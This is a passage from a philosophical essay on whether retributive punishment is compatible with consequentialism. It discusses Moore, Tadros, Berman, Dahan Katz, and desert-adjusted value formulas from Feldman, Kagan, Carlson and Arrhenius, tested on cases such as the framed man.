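The second step is harder. Nietzsche thought that the wish to punish grows out of *ressentiment*, which Moore himself describes as a mix of fear, cruelty, envy, sadism and self-deception, among other things. If our judgment about the rapist comes from *ressentiment*, it is poor evidence about justice. The judgment may also be an old product of evolution, but that doesn't make it reliable, any more than it makes tribalism reliable. A retributivist can reply that wanting retribution differs from wanting revenge. Robert Nozick, for example, thought that an avenger takes pleasure in another person's suffering, while someone who wants retribution may feel nothing or be pleased that justice is done. The distinction is real, but people are not very good at telling which of the two they want.

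Moore responds by imagining that he himself has committed some horrible act of violence. He hopes that he would "feel guilty unto death" and would welcome punishment. This is clever, because a person who condemns himself is not obviously moved by cruelty or envy. Moore then says that it would be elitist and condescending to hold that he would deserve to suffer for such a crime but an ordinary criminal would not.

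Critics of this argument object that a person may do things to himself that others may not do to him. For example, a remorseful man may give away all his savings, but his neighbours may not take them. They also object that Moore is guessing at the feelings of a violent criminal without having been one. Nietzsche would add that guilt is a kind of sickness in which people turn their cruelty on themselves.

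Douglas Husak asks why the feeling of guilt would not be enough, an objection that seems especially damaging. Moore's thought experiment makes it plausible that a murderer ought to feel terrible, but it does not follow that anyone should also imprison him for ten years. We probably picture the rapist on his beach as untroubled by what he did. If we instead imagine him lying awake every night in horror at it, his sentence seems somewhat less outrageous, though many people would still think he had got off too lightly.

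### Other explanations of the judgment

Berman's *Rehabilitating Retributivism* (2013) defends retributivism against the philosopher Victor Tadros, who attacked it in *The Ends of Harm* (2011). Berman begins with a simpler comparison than Moore's. In one world Hitler lives happily after committing his crimes, and in another he suffers because of them. Nothing else differs, and his fate neither deters nor encourages anyone. Retributivists believe the second world is better.

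Tadros thinks that we can explain this reaction without supposing that Hitler's suffering is good. He agrees that it is good for wrongdoers to recognize that they have done wrong. In a healthy person this recognition nearly always hurts, so we easily mistake the pain for the thing that matters. He also thinks that when a crime causes harm that somebody has to bear, it should fall on the person who chose to risk it and not on the innocent. (This second explanation doesn't seem to help with the island, since sending the rapist there leaves no harm for anyone else to bear.)

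Berman responds by changing the two worlds so that the wrongdoer understands in both that he did wrong. In one he remembers reading Nietzsche at college and manages not to feel bad about what he did, and in the other he is in anguish. People who still prefer the world with the anguish have some reason to accept retributivism, though Berman admits that it is not conclusive. Tadros likewise claims only that his alternative explanations show we may not need retributivism, not that they refute it.

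Rosebury offers a starker pair of worlds. In one, a hundred cruel people enjoy torturing a hundred victims to death, and then the world ends. In the other, the same things happen, but the torturers are made to suffer before the end. Rosebury thinks that if we had to create one of these worlds, we should create the one without the punishment. The punishment would do nothing for the victims and would only add more suffering.

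He explains our dislike of impunity by the setting in which we usually meet it. In a society like ours, letting criminals go weakens deterrence and respect for the law, and makes other citizens feel that the authorities have abandoned them and rewarded unfairness. On this view, Moore can stipulate that the island has none of these effects, but our indignation may not adjust to that.

That is a reasonable suspicion, but it applies to Rosebury's worlds as well. If our feelings are unreliable about a secret island, they are presumably unreliable about a universe that ends the moment a torture session does. Rosebury makes a similar point about another example. You must get information from a terrorist to save a million lives, and you can do it equally well by torturing either him or his innocent wife, who is in better health and would recover sooner. Someone who gives desert no weight seems committed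 to torturing the wife. Rosebury accepts that her lesser suffering, taken in isolation, is better than her husband's greater suffering. But he thinks there is a good moral reason to choose the terrorist, because the terrorist has broken the norms he would have to appeal to in order to complain, and his wife has not.

This explains why guilt makes a difference when somebody has to suffer. It doesn't help the judge in the rapist's case, where nobody has to suffer. The rapist may have no right to complain about prison, but as Rosebury says, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to send him there.

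### Organic unities and Ross's two worlds

Even if the judgment about the rapist is right and his comfort makes the outcome worse, it is puzzling how adding pain to a world could improve it. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore (not Michael Moore) had a principle that would explain this. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. He thought that a beautiful object nobody ever sees has little value, as does bare consciousness, but that the conscious enjoyment of a beautiful object has a great deal.

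Moore applied the principle to punishment. Wickedness is bad and pain is bad, but the two together may be less bad than the wickedness alone. In an invented example, a crime is worth -10 and the criminal's pain -3. The sum is -13, so the punishment has made things worse. But if the fit between the crime and the pain is worth +5, the total is -8, which is better than the unpunished crime, even though the pain is still worth -3. Moore left open whether a combination of crime and punishment could ever be positively good, and retributivists don't need it to be.

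The principle also answers the old objection that if deserved suffering is good, retributivists ought to hope for more crime so that there can be more punishment. On these numbers, a world with no crime scores 0, which is higher than the score of a world with a punished crime. Dahan Katz (2023) makes the same point without numbers in *The Dogma of Opposing Welfare and Retribution*, arguing that retributivists hate the original wrong as much as anyone does and value punishment only as a response to it.

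W. D. Ross argued for a similar conclusion in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He compared two imaginary states of the universe with equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the other the reverse is true. Ross thought hardly anyone would hesitate to call the first better. Since the totals are equal, the difference must lie in who gets the pleasure and who gets the pain. He therefore added the matching of happiness to virtue to his list of intrinsic goods, along with virtue, pleasure and knowledge.

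Ross's comparison is easier to accept than the case of the rapist because we can agree with it without approving of any extra suffering. For the same reason, it gives weaker support to the claim that deserved punishment is good in itself. Perhaps we object to the bad universe only because good people are miserable there, and would be happy for the vicious to enjoy themselves if it harmed nobody. And because both universes contain the same total happiness, someone could agree with Ross and use desert only to break ties between outcomes with equal happiness.

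Ross also noticed a gap between the good he described and criminal punishment. He valued a fit between virtue and happiness over a whole life, but a court that punishes one burglary knows little about the offender's overall virtue or happiness. Some criminals have suffered more wrong than they have done, and punishing them might make the fit worse. Tadros similarly objects that if well-being should track desert at all, it should track the quality of a person's character or conduct over a lifetime.

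Berman avoids the difficulty by revising the claim about what wrongdoers deserve. On his account, someone who does wrong deserves that her life go less well than it would have if she had not done it. The reduction should be proportionate to her blameworthiness, and she should understand why it is happening. A court therefore needs to make a burglar's life go worse than it otherwise would have, by an amount that fits the burglary, and does not need to know whether his life has been fortunate overall. The account also explains what is wrong with the island, where the rapist's life goes no worse because of his crime and may even go better. Berman admits that he has not said much in defence of the account. He mainly supports it by comparing worlds in which people who act rightly tend to have better lives with worlds in which the quality of people's lives is unrelated to how they act. He thinks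 many of his opponents would find it hard to deny that the former are better in at least one way.

G. E. Moore and Ross both included desert in their accounts of the good, but only Moore was a consequentialist. Ross thought promoting good outcomes was one duty among several. Zaibert (2018), in *Punishment, Values, and Justifications*, emphasizes that Moore, an unusual utilitarian, can be read as endorsing retributivism. If this reading is right, one person can judge every act by its outcome and still prefer that the rapist go to prison.

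Zaibert himself holds that suffering is bad by default but that deserved suffering can improve a whole even if nothing else comes of it. He concedes that it is unclear when it does so, how much value it adds, or exactly why. He thinks that forgiveness can add value in the same way, so that someone who punishes justifiably still gives up something valuable and gets her hands dirty. Zaibert regards these as difficulties worth having, and for someone who wants to understand punishment they may be. They are more awkward for a consequentialist, who needs at least a rough idea of what each thing is worth. (Fred Feldman's formula, discussed below, is an attempt to put numbers on it.)

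### Whether suffering can ever be good

Retribution seemed to H. L. A. Hart "a mysterious piece of moral alchemy" in which two evils, wickedness and suffering, turn into a good. The idea that suffering could be good is morally repugnant according to T. M. Scanlon and barbaric according to Tadros. Tadros wants everyone's life to go well, including wrongdoers' lives, and thinks few claims need more defence than the claim that another person's suffering is valuable.

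Hart's remark fairly describes an organic unity but isn't an argument against one. Zaibert points out that if you rearrange the parts of a musical masterpiece, you get something worth far less, so the order of parts can matter a great deal. That does not show that this arrangement, a wrong followed by the wrongdoer's pain, is valuable. Rosebury recalls a religious believer who told him that a crime makes the world sick and that a fitting punishment makes it healthy again. Rosebury wonders why hurting someone who has hurt others would not make the world sicker.

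Answering that the punishment achieves justice doesn't help. Plato's Socrates thought that a just man harms nobody, and Hume described criminal punishment as a temporary suspension of the ordinary rules of justice. Since people who reject retribution can also use the word "justice", Rosebury concludes that it adds only "rhetorical dignity" to a view that someone must already hold on other grounds. He seems right about the word, but Moore's case does not depend on it, because Moore also appeals to what we think about particular offenders.

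Tadros tried to prove that suffering is never good by examining the kinds of suffering that punishment causes. As Berman reports the argument, much of this suffering is frustration at not being able to do something. It is bad for a prisoner to suffer because he can't do good things, such as having a decent relationship with his daughter. If it were good for him to suffer because he can't commit rape, we would have to make sure that he kept wanting to. And it would be absurd to be glad that he wants to do something neutral, such as watching grass grow, because he will be miserable when he can't. That leaves physical pain, and Tadros replies that it is barbaric to think that flogging an offender produces something good.

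Berman replies that a retributivist can wish that the rapist had no desire to rape, and still think that, since he does have it, it is better that he suffer from being unable to satisfy it. Prisoners also want to watch television and eat ice cream, and a retributivist can think it good that prison frustrates these wishes without celebrating them. As for flogging, Berman suggests that the practice is barbaric and may brutalize the people who carry it out and the society that allows it, so an offender could deserve physical pain even though nobody should inflict it.

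Berman has the stronger position in this exchange, mainly because Tadros said that the retributivist claim was demonstrably false and has not met that demanding standard. But nothing in Berman's replies would persuade someone who sees no difference between the two Hitlers except that one is in pain. Their dispute has limited bearing on compatibility, since a consequentialist who values deserved suffering may be mistaken and still be consistent.

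### Punishment as a duty

Some retributivists think that Hart, Scanlon and Tadros have attacked a claim that retributivism does not need. Adil Haque, a legal philosopher, replied to Tadros that if we have a duty to punish wrongdoers, that duty can justify punishing them whether or not the results are good. Haque also denies that goodness gives us reasons at all, so he thinks that even if deserved punishment were intrinsically good, its goodness could not help to justify it.

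Leora Dahan Katz gives the fullest account of where such a duty might come from, starting from her idea that carrying on as before can amount to acquiescing in a wrong. In *Response Retributivism* (2021), she describes the duty as one of dissociating oneself from the way the wrongdoer devalued other people. On this view, we are right to impose the harm of punishment, but the harm is not good. She infers that we also have a duty to make our ways of punishing milder.

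In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dahan Katz says that a person who stands by while someone drowns fails to respect the value of that person's life, and that a person who ignores a serious wrong fails in a similar though lesser way. Rescuing someone may also send a message about the value of human life, but that isn't why we do it, and she thinks the same is true of punishment. She disagrees with philosophers such as Jean Hampton, who held that a criminal's act expresses the false claim that he is worth more than his victim, and that punishment corrects this claim.

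With the faked footage, the judge who sends the rapist to the island gives the public the same message that a real prison would, but she has not responded to the rape. The state has pretended to reject what the man did while providing him with a pleasant life. Kant's second reason for executing the murderer, that the murderer's society would otherwise share in his guilt, also seems closer to Dahan Katz's duty than to Michael Moore's intrinsic good.

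People can dissociate themselves from a wrong by condemning it or by breaking off relations with the wrongdoer, so Dahan Katz needs to explain why the state should have to lock him up. She grants that censure is sometimes enough, and says that the proper response depends on how serious the wrong was, how culpable the wrongdoer was, and what the relationship allows. But she does not fully explain what about the relationship between a state and an offender makes taking away his liberty the right response.

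Zaibert doubts that there can be a retributivism of this kind. He argues that it is contradictory to be a retributivist and agree with Bentham that all punishment is in itself evil. This seems too quick. Bentham believed both that punishment is bad in itself and that only good results could justify it. Someone can accept the first belief and reject the second, just as someone can think that keeping a promise will leave everyone slightly worse off and still think that she ought to keep it.

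So an appeal to duty answers the charge that retributivists value suffering, but it also removes the easiest way of making retributivism compatible with consequentialism. If neither the rapist's suffering nor his punishment makes an outcome better, a consequentialist can count nothing in favor of prison and must send him to the island. Dahan Katz notes that consequentialists cannot adopt this version of retributivism.

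A consequentialist could try counting the performance of the duty as a good, so that an outcome is better if the state has responded properly to a wrong. Some retributivists do say that what has value is the act of responding to the wrongdoer and not what he feels. But a duty to respond to this offender then becomes an aim of having as many proper responses as possible, which may recommend neglecting one to secure several. (David Dolinko thought that this result made Moore's theory incoherent, as a later case will show.)

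Berman suggests a position in between. He proposes that when someone deserves something, it is better that she get it, and that any person or institution responsible for such matters has a duty of justice to provide it. A consequentialist can accept the claim about what is better without accepting the duty. She would then agree with Berman that the rapist's comfort is bad, but not that justice requires the judge to end it regardless of what might be gained by leaving him there.

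### Welfare, and the demand for more punishment

Even if duty-based retributivism is not consequentialist, its defenders may care about people's welfare, and Dahan Katz argues that they should. She is responding to writers such as Martha Nussbaum and Vincent Chiao, who treat retribution and concern for welfare as rivals. Chiao discusses *DeShaney v. Winnebago County*, a case about a boy who was severely injured after the authorities in Wisconsin left him at home through a long period of abuse by his father. The US Supreme Court held that the state had no duty to protect him, although it did have a duty to punish his father afterwards. Chiao associates this position with retributivism.

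Dahan Katz agrees that the decision was bad but thinks Chiao blames the wrong theory. The Court took a very narrow view of what a state is for. A retributivist can say both that officials should have removed the boy from the house and that the father deserved punishment. Retributivism is only a theory of what justifies punishment, so it gives no reason to oppose better schools, housing or health care.

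She also thinks that both concerns can come from respect for people's equal worth. That respect gives us a reason to protect people before anyone attacks them, and a reason to respond when someone does. Measures that look only to the future don't respond to the attack. If a university raises awareness among its students after a sexual assault, it does something useful, but it had the same reason to do so the day before, so the programme isn't a response to that particular assault.

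Dahan Katz admits that some tension remains, since retributivists will sometimes recommend more suffering than they need to. But she says utilitarians will too, because they will choose a policy with more punishment if it produces higher total welfare. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the utilitarian can always point to people who are better off because of the additional suffering, while the judge who chooses prison over the island can't. Dahan Katz has shown that someone can consistently want both welfare and retribution, but that person will sometimes have to give up some of one to get the other.

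According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Husak asked in a 2026 paper on taking retributive value seriously why hardly any retributivists seem enthusiastic about punishing more people. Many crimes go unpunished. If deserved punishment is good in itself, each of them is a missed opportunity, and one might expect retributivists to campaign for more police and more prisons.

Husak considers five explanations for the lack of enthusiasm. One is that punishing the deserving has very little value, but then desert would do little to justify the prisons we already have. Desert might still be required for punishment and help determine its severity, but a negative retributivist can accept that without thinking deserved punishment is good at all. Another explanation is that competing values outweigh the value of punishing the deserving, which is easier to believe given what prisons cost and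 how often courts make mistakes. It also fits Michael Moore's insistence that retributivists care about more than retribution.

Someone who bases punishment on duty can also reply that a duty to respond to wrongs, and to do so as mildly as possible, does not require producing as much punishment as one can. A consequentialist who counts deserved punishment as a good cannot give this reply. She has to decide how large the good is, because that determines how many more people she should want to see in prison.

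## Feldman's formula: adding desert to the value of outcomes

In 1995 the American philosopher Fred Feldman proposed a way to measure desert numerically. He wanted to keep the idea that we ought always to make the world as good as we can, while answering the objection that utilitarianism ignores justice. His proposal matters for punishment because anyone who wants to promote deserved punishment has to compare it with other goods, and his formula is the best-known attempt to show how.

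### Adjusting each pleasure and pain

In his introduction to a reprint of *Adjusting utility for justice*, Feldman (1997) imagines a world of Haves and Have Nots. The Haves are cruel and get great pleasure from stolen goods that rightfully belong to the Have Nots. The Have Nots have suffered all their lives and treat everyone decently. You can give some extra goods to either group, and the total pleasure will be the same either way, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer the Have Nots.

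Feldman keeps the instruction to maximize value but changes how value is calculated. An ordinary hedonistic utilitarian scores a pleasure or pain by how strong it is and how long it lasts. Feldman scores it by how much the person receives and how much they deserve, then adds up the scores. Feldman (1997) explains in *Desert* that considerations of justice then help determine which world is best, so someone who always aims at the best world can't be accused of ignoring justice. He uses pleasure and pain mainly for simplicity, and the formula would work just as well with a broader notion of well-being.

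What people deserve depends on more than their crimes. Arrhenius, in *Desert as Fit*, lists the factors Feldman had in mind, which include a person's moral worth, rights, past efforts and past share of pleasure and pain. A burglar who has had a wretched life might therefore deserve some pleasure on balance, even though he also committed a burglary. Feldman's six principles describe how desert changes the value of what people get:

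| What the person deserves | Effect on the value of their pleasure | Effect on the value of their pain |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure (positive desert) | Better | Worse |
| Pain (negative desert) | Less good | Less bad |
| Neither (neutral desert) | No change | No change |

For example, if someone deserves 10 units of pleasure and gets 10, Feldman scores this as +20. Adjusting for desert is enough to settle the case of the Haves and Have Nots, because the same pleasure is worth more when it goes to the Have Nots.

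The principle that matters most for punishment is that negative desert makes pain less bad, but this isn't enough for a positive retributivist. Suppose that 10 units of pain score -10 when an innocent person suffers them and -3 when a robber deserves them. Hurting the robber is then better than hurting an innocent person, but hurting nobody is better still. The formula would give a reason to punish the robber only if his suffering raised the score.

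Feldman left open whether deserved pain is good or merely neutral. Feit and Kershnar, in *Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, reproduce two graphs he drew for the pain of people who deserve pain. Their pain is worth zero in one graph and can be positively good in the other. He also drew two graphs for their pleasure, which is worth zero in one and is positively bad in the other, a version he called more extreme. If we combine the two graphs that assign zero, neither a wrongdoer's pain nor his pleasure affects the value of an outcome. It makes no difference to that value whether the robber goes to prison or to the beach, or whether his jailers torture him for years. A consequentialist could then impose any punishment, however savage, that prevented even a trivial crime.

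Feldman cannot have wanted that result. *Feldman's Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism and Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2003) quotes him as saying that it is "not so good" for someone who deserves pain to get more or less of it than he deserves, and that this reflects the idea of fitting the punishment to the crime. To fit that remark, the formula must give its highest score when the person gets exactly the pain he deserves, and a lower score when he gets more or less.

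### Kagan's mountains

Shelly Kagan has worked out what a function of this shape would look like. *The Geometry of Desert* (Kagan 2005) begins with a factory explosion that injures two workers, Amos and Boris, when there is only one dose of painkiller. If Boris caused the explosion through negligence, most of us would give the dose to Amos. We would gladly treat both men if we had two doses, so this doesn't mean that Boris deserves to be in pain. But if Boris caused the explosion on purpose to hurt Amos, some people would think it better to leave him in pain even if there were plenty of painkiller. Kagan calls these people retributivists, and those who think that nobody deserves to suffer moderates.

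One way to express the difference is to multiply each person's gains in well-being by a number based on their culpability. The number might be 1 for Amos, 0.8 for someone slightly at fault and 0.3 for someone vicious. A moderate never lets the number fall below zero. A retributivist might give a very vicious person -0.3, so that any improvement in his life makes the outcome worse. But a constant negative multiplier also implies that the more he suffers, the better the outcome, without limit, which no sensible retributivist believes.

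Kagan therefore replaces the multiplier with a graph shaped like a mountain. The horizontal axis shows how well a person's life goes, and the vertical axis shows how good this is from the standpoint of desert alone. The peak is at the level of well-being the person deserves. A saint's peak is far to the right, and a murderer's is further left. Moderates can accept this graph as long as no peak is to the left of zero, where life is worse than nothing.

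Justifying ordinary punishments does not require a peak below zero. Suppose a burglar would have deserved a life worth 50 if he had stayed honest, but now deserves one worth 40 because of the burglary. If his life is worth 50, he is to the right of his peak, and taking away 10 improves matters from the standpoint of desert. This resembles Berman's view that a wrongdoer deserves a life that goes less well than it otherwise would have. So a consequentialist can think a burglar deserves prison without thinking anyone deserves a life of misery. She needs peaks below zero only if she thinks some people have done things so terrible that it would be better if their lives were not worth living.

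Kagan also argues that the mountains should not all have the same slopes. If either a saint or a sinner must get 10 units less than they deserve, he thinks it better to shortchange the sinner, and if one of them must get 10 units too much, it is better to overpay the saint. As people become more vicious, then, it matters less that they get less than they deserve and more that they get more. This seems right for bonuses and painkillers but is awkward for punishment, because it implies that excessive punishment of a very vicious person is hardly bad at all from the standpoint of desert. Many retributivists believe the opposite, that punishing someone too harshly is a worse injustice than letting him off lightly. (They could reject this part of Kagan's theory and keep the mountains.)

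### Problems with the numbers

Feldman's critics found that his principles and his examples did not match. *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* (1997), by Ingmar Persson, distinguishes three readings of his proposal. On the merit reading, the more a person deserves, the more her pleasure is worth. On the fit reading, the value depends on how closely what she gets matches what she deserves. The third reading combines the two. Feldman's principles suggest the merit reading, but he also said that the life of a person who deserves 100 units of pleasure and gets only 1 is worth -49. On the merit reading, her one unit should be worth more than a unit received by someone who deserves less.

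The fit reading is clearly better for punishment. The merit reading implies that the worse a criminal is, the less his pain matters, no matter how much he has already suffered, so it sets no limit on his sentence. The fit reading does set a limit, because a sentence that is too long fits as badly as one that is too short.

Persson thought that none of the readings was adequate, partly because justice involves comparisons between people. Suppose two equally guilty robbers each deserve ten years, but one has already received only five. It may seem unfair to make the other serve ten. Feldman's formula misses this because it scores each person separately. Kagan thinks a full theory of desert should include such comparisons, and proposes that people are treated fairly relative to one another when everyone's treatment departs from what they deserve in the same direction and with the same loss of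 value. On this view, ten years would be exactly what the second robber deserves, but unfair compared with the first robber's five.

Feit and Kershnar doubt that comparisons matter in themselves. They imagine two saints on separate islands who both deserve 20 units of well-being, although one has 8 and the other has 4. If an infection costs the better-off saint part of his hand and brings him down to 4, they see no way in which this is an improvement. They also discuss Thomas Hurka's example of a state that executes every black murderer who deserves it but only some of the white ones. This seems worse than merely letting some murderers escape, but they attribute the additional badness to racism and its effects. Even if comparisons do matter in themselves, Persson's objection doesn't threaten the whole project, because a consequentialist can add them to the value function.

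In *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert* (1997), Erik Carlson objected to Feldman's formula because it violates two requirements he proposed for distributing pleasure. If there is exactly enough pleasure to give everyone what they deserve, the best distribution should do so. If everyone deserves the same amount, nobody should get more than anyone else. Suppose two people each deserve 100 units of pleasure and there are only 100 units to share. Feldman scored a person who deserves 100 at 200 if she gets it all and at -50 if she gets nothing, so giving everything to one person scores 150. On Carlson's reading of Feldman's graph, someone who gets 50 scores about 60, so an equal split scores about 120, and giving one person everything comes out better. Peter Vallentyne read the same graph as giving 75 for a half share, which would give the two distributions the same score.

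Feldman's principles about neutral desert also violate Carlson's requirements. If pleasure and pain count at face value for people who deserve neither, then causing one such person 10 units of pain to give another 10 units of pleasure is no worse than leaving both alone. Feldman later told Arrhenius that his original statement of these principles had been confused.

Carlson suggested a replacement. If a person deserves d and gets a smaller amount p, the value is d - (d - p)^m, where m is greater than 1. If m is 2, someone who deserves 10 scores 9 if she gets 9, but -6 if she gets 6. Large shortfalls lower the value much more than small ones, so it is better to share equally among people with equal desert. If a person gets more than she deserves, the value is d + (p - d)^k, where k is between 0 and 1, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

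Carlson's formula works well for distributing benefits, but it gives no reason to punish anyone. Suppose that k is one half and a man deserves -10. If he suffers 10, his score is -10. If he enjoys 6, he has 16 more than he deserves. The square root of 16 is 4, and adding 4 to -10 gives a score of -6. More pleasure always raises the score, even for the worst criminal. Someone who uses the formula can therefore care a good deal about desert without ever wanting punishment for its own sake.

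Arrhenius proposed adding two separate values, one for a person's well-being and one for how well it fits what she deserves. He also thought that an increase in fit should be worth less the closer someone already is to what she deserves. He showed that this version satisfies both of Carlson's requirements. A simple example shows what it implies for punishment.

Suppose a robber deserves 10 units of pain, and the loss from a bad fit is the square of the gap between the pain he suffers and the pain he deserves, divided by 4. If he suffers nothing, the gap is 10 and his total is -25. If he suffers the full 10, the fit is perfect, but the pain still counts, so the total is -10. If he suffers 8, the pain subtracts 8 and the bad fit subtracts 1, for a total of -9, which is the best available score. Under the formula, we have a reason to punish him but should stop before he has suffered all he deserves,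 because the last units of pain improve the fit very little and hurt as much as the first.

The same thing happens whenever the gains from a better fit shrink smoothly to nothing as the punishment approaches the deserved amount. A positive retributivist could accept this result, since she can believe that desert is a reason to punish and that suffering is a reason to stop. But she would have to give up the claim that the deserved sentence is ideal, leaving aside its other effects. The ideal amount of punishment depends heavily on the weight given to desert. If we divide the square of the gap by 40 instead of 4, sparing the robber lowers the outcome's value by only 2.5, while punishing him fully lowers it by 10, so it is better to let him go.

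Hurka objected that Feldman's formula makes deserved pain purely good, so that we ought to feel only pleasure when the state inflicts it. If pain and fit have separate values, we can be satisfied that justice is being done and also be pained by the suffering. Feldman later held that neither pain nor desert has basic value alone, and only the combination of a person's experience with what she deserves does. Arrhenius replies on Feldman's behalf that we can still regret that the punishment is bad for the offender, even if it makes the world better. This seems a sufficient answer, and how we ought to feel does not change which outcome scores highest.

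### Whether a punished crime could be a net gain

In the numerical example that illustrated G. E. Moore's organic unities, a punished crime was still worse than no crime. With other numbers, a punished crime could be better than no crime, and a consequentialist would then have a reason to encourage crimes, as long as she could catch the criminals. Hugo Bedau made the milder complaint in 1977 that retributivists are in principle indifferent between a world without crime and a world full of horrible crimes that are all fully punished. Scheid (1997) answers in *Constructing a Theory of Punishment, Desert, and the Distribution of Punishments* that even a pure retributivist can rank a world without crime first, one with punished crimes second and one with unpunished crimes last.

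That ranking is consistent, but someone who uses a formula has to choose numbers that produce it. Suppose that a mugger causes his victim 10 units of undeserved pain, that undeserved pain counts double, and that each unit of deserved pain is worth some positive amount g. The crime scores -20. If the mugger deserves and receives 10 units of pain, his punishment scores 10g. No crime scores zero, so the crime and punishment together score higher than no crime whenever g is greater than 2.

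A retributivist cannot avoid this just by insisting that a unit of deserved pain never adds more value than a unit of undeserved pain subtracts, because offenders often deserve to suffer more than their victims did. Suppose a man fires at a sleeping stranger and misses, and the stranger never finds out. Nobody has suffered, so the crime has a value of zero, but the gunman deserves a serious punishment. If deserved pain has any positive value, the failed murder followed by the punishment is a net gain.

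The value function therefore has to count the wrong itself as bad, apart from any pain it causes. Let B be the badness of a crime, counting both the harm and the wrong, and let R be the value gained by punishing it, after subtracting any badness in the pain of punishment. The unpunished crime scores -B and the punished crime scores R - B. To get Scheid's ranking, R must be greater than zero, so that punishment is worth something, and less than B, so that it never makes up for the crime.

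We may be able to get the same result less arbitrarily by considering how high the peaks in Kagan's graphs are, as well as how far left they can be. Kagan describes a view on which every peak is at the level of the horizontal axis, so giving people what they deserve removes something bad but adds nothing good. If so, punishing a murderer can at most eliminate the badness of his going unpunished. The murder created that badness, since he would not otherwise have deserved punishment, so nobody could gain by committing a murder in order to eliminate it. A positive retributivist can accept this, because removing something bad is a good enough reason to punish.

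Kagan also considers a view that makes the problem worse, on which giving people what they deserve matters more when they deserve a great deal of happiness or suffering. Suppose that the value of a perfect fit equals the number of units deserved. An ordinary man who deserves 10 units of happiness and gets them contributes 10. If he becomes a murderer who deserves 50 units of suffering and gets them, he contributes 50. From the standpoint of desert alone, his life now adds more value to the world than it did before. To conclude that the world is worse overall, we have to rely on his lost happiness and the harm to his victim.

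Feit and Kershnar take the safest position, which is that a person who deserves to suffer always lowers the total value of an outcome, but lowers it least when he suffers exactly as much as he deserves. On this view, punishing him is better than sparing him, but it would have been better still if he had never deserved punishment. A punished crime therefore can't be a net gain, as long as the person would otherwise have had a reasonably good life.

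The qualification matters because, on the formula, making someone morally worse can also raise the value of an outcome. Suppose an innocent man is in prison and nobody can free him. His pain is undeserved, so it makes the world much worse. If a guard tempted him into trying to kill someone with a gun that the guard knew was empty, the prisoner would deserve at least some of his pain, and his treatment would better fit what he deserves. Corrupting him to make his imprisonment fairer is obviously not an improvement, so the badness of attempted murder has to outweigh anything gained by the better fit. This applies to any value function on which deserved pain is better than undeserved pain, not only Feldman's.

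Comparing outcomes that contain different people raises a further difficulty. In *Axiological Retributivism and the Desert Neutrality Paradox*, Campbell (2022) considers the view that an outcome can have positive value because someone gets the bad thing she deserves. Campbell argues that this view supports the claim that, for some range of bad lives, adding a deserving person whose life falls anywhere in that range makes the outcome neither better nor worse with respect to desert. This claim conflicts with others about value that seem very plausible. A court can ignore the paradox when choosing a sentence because its choice doesn't change who exists, but anyone who wants a complete ranking of outcomes has to address it.

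Even a function that avoids these problems may support criminal punishment less than retributivists hope. Feit and Kershnar think that if a criminal escapes the police and then suffers the right amount in a crippling car accident, this is intrinsically as good as suffering through a reliable legal process. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2026 revision) defines retributive justice partly by the claim that it is right or good for a legitimate punisher to impose the deserved punishment. A consequentialist could count only suffering that a legitimate punisher imposes, but Feldman's formula counts suffering from any source, so it gives the state no reason to arrest a robber who is about to suffer enough from an illness.

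Feit and Kershnar also think that giving wrongdoers what they deserve should often have lower priority than giving good people what they deserve. They suggest that this might justify moving some money away from the criminal justice system, though deterrence and the need to lock up dangerous people would complicate the argument. This offers one answer to Husak's question about why retributivists don't campaign for more prisons. Someone who counts desert as a good must also consider people who have committed no crime, many of whom have much less than they deserve.

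### The framed man again

*Taking Justice Too Seriously* (1995), Vallentyne's reply to Feldman, opens with the charge that utilitarians must sometimes sacrifice the innocent. Feldman's formula was supposed to protect them from this charge, and the case of the judge facing the mob is a natural test of whether it does.

Suppose that the framed man would suffer 100 units of pain, and that if the judge refuses to frame him, the mob will make five other people suffer 50 units each. An ordinary utilitarian compares 100 with 250 and frames him. Now suppose that undeserved pain counts k times as much as it otherwise would. Neither the framed man nor the mob's victims deserve their pain, so the comparison is now between 100k and 250k. Framing him is better for every positive value of k, and the difference between the two outcomes grows in proportion to k.

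In the story of the riot, everyone who might suffer is innocent, so the judge cannot use desert to distinguish between them. The formula would help if the mob's victims were guilty of something. If they were vicious enough for Kagan's multiplier of 0.3, sparing them would be worth only 75, and the judge should refuse to frame the man. The formula helps in the same way with the Haves and Have Nots, where the people who would benefit from the injustice deserve less than the people it would harm.

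Feldman counts rights among the things that affect desert, so he might say that the framed man deserves better because he has a right not to be hanged for a crime he didn't commit. But the other five have a right not to be attacked by a mob. The result would change only if each unit of the framed man's pain counted more than two and a half times as much as each unit of theirs, and nothing about what he deserves explains why it should.

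A value function that penalizes large departures from desert more heavily than small ones seems more promising, because the framed man suffers more than any one of the others. Suppose that all six people deserve neither pleasure nor pain, and that m in Carlson's formula is 2. The framed man's pain lowers an outcome's value by 100 squared, or 10,000, and the pain of the others lowers it by five times 50 squared, or 12,500, so the judge should still frame him. If m is 3, the figures are 1,000,000 and 625,000, and she should refuse.

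But this protects him only because his suffering is concentrated in one person. If the mob would hurt nine people instead of five, framing him is better again even when m is 3. If the mob would hurt each victim as badly as the court would hurt him, framing him is better for any m as soon as there are two victims. In a massacre, for example, the victims suffer at least as much as a man who is hanged. The formula also gives the same result for the framed man as for someone who would suffer just as much from a landslide, although the objection to framing him was not just that he would suffer a lot.

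*Readjusting Utility for Justice* (Cooley 2000) similarly concludes that Feldman's theory as a whole may escape the exact counterexamples that defeat other forms of utilitarianism, but that versions of them still apply to it. The calculation about the mob suggests that changing Feldman's particular numbers would not solve this problem. Carlson and Arrhenius repaired the way the formula distributes benefits, and the formula can also be changed so that a punished crime does not count as a gain. But no such repair will protect the innocent man from being framed as long as undeserved suffering counts equally whoever causes it and the judge must choose the smallest total.

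Vallentyne, according to Carlson, proposed a formula he considered better than Feldman's but did not endorse it, because he thought it more plausible to include justice directly, through rights that limit what people may do, rather than through the value of outcomes. The framed man's right would then forbid the judge to hang him even if hanging him produced the best outcome. This answers the case well, but it abandons the instruction to maximize, which Feldman wanted to keep.

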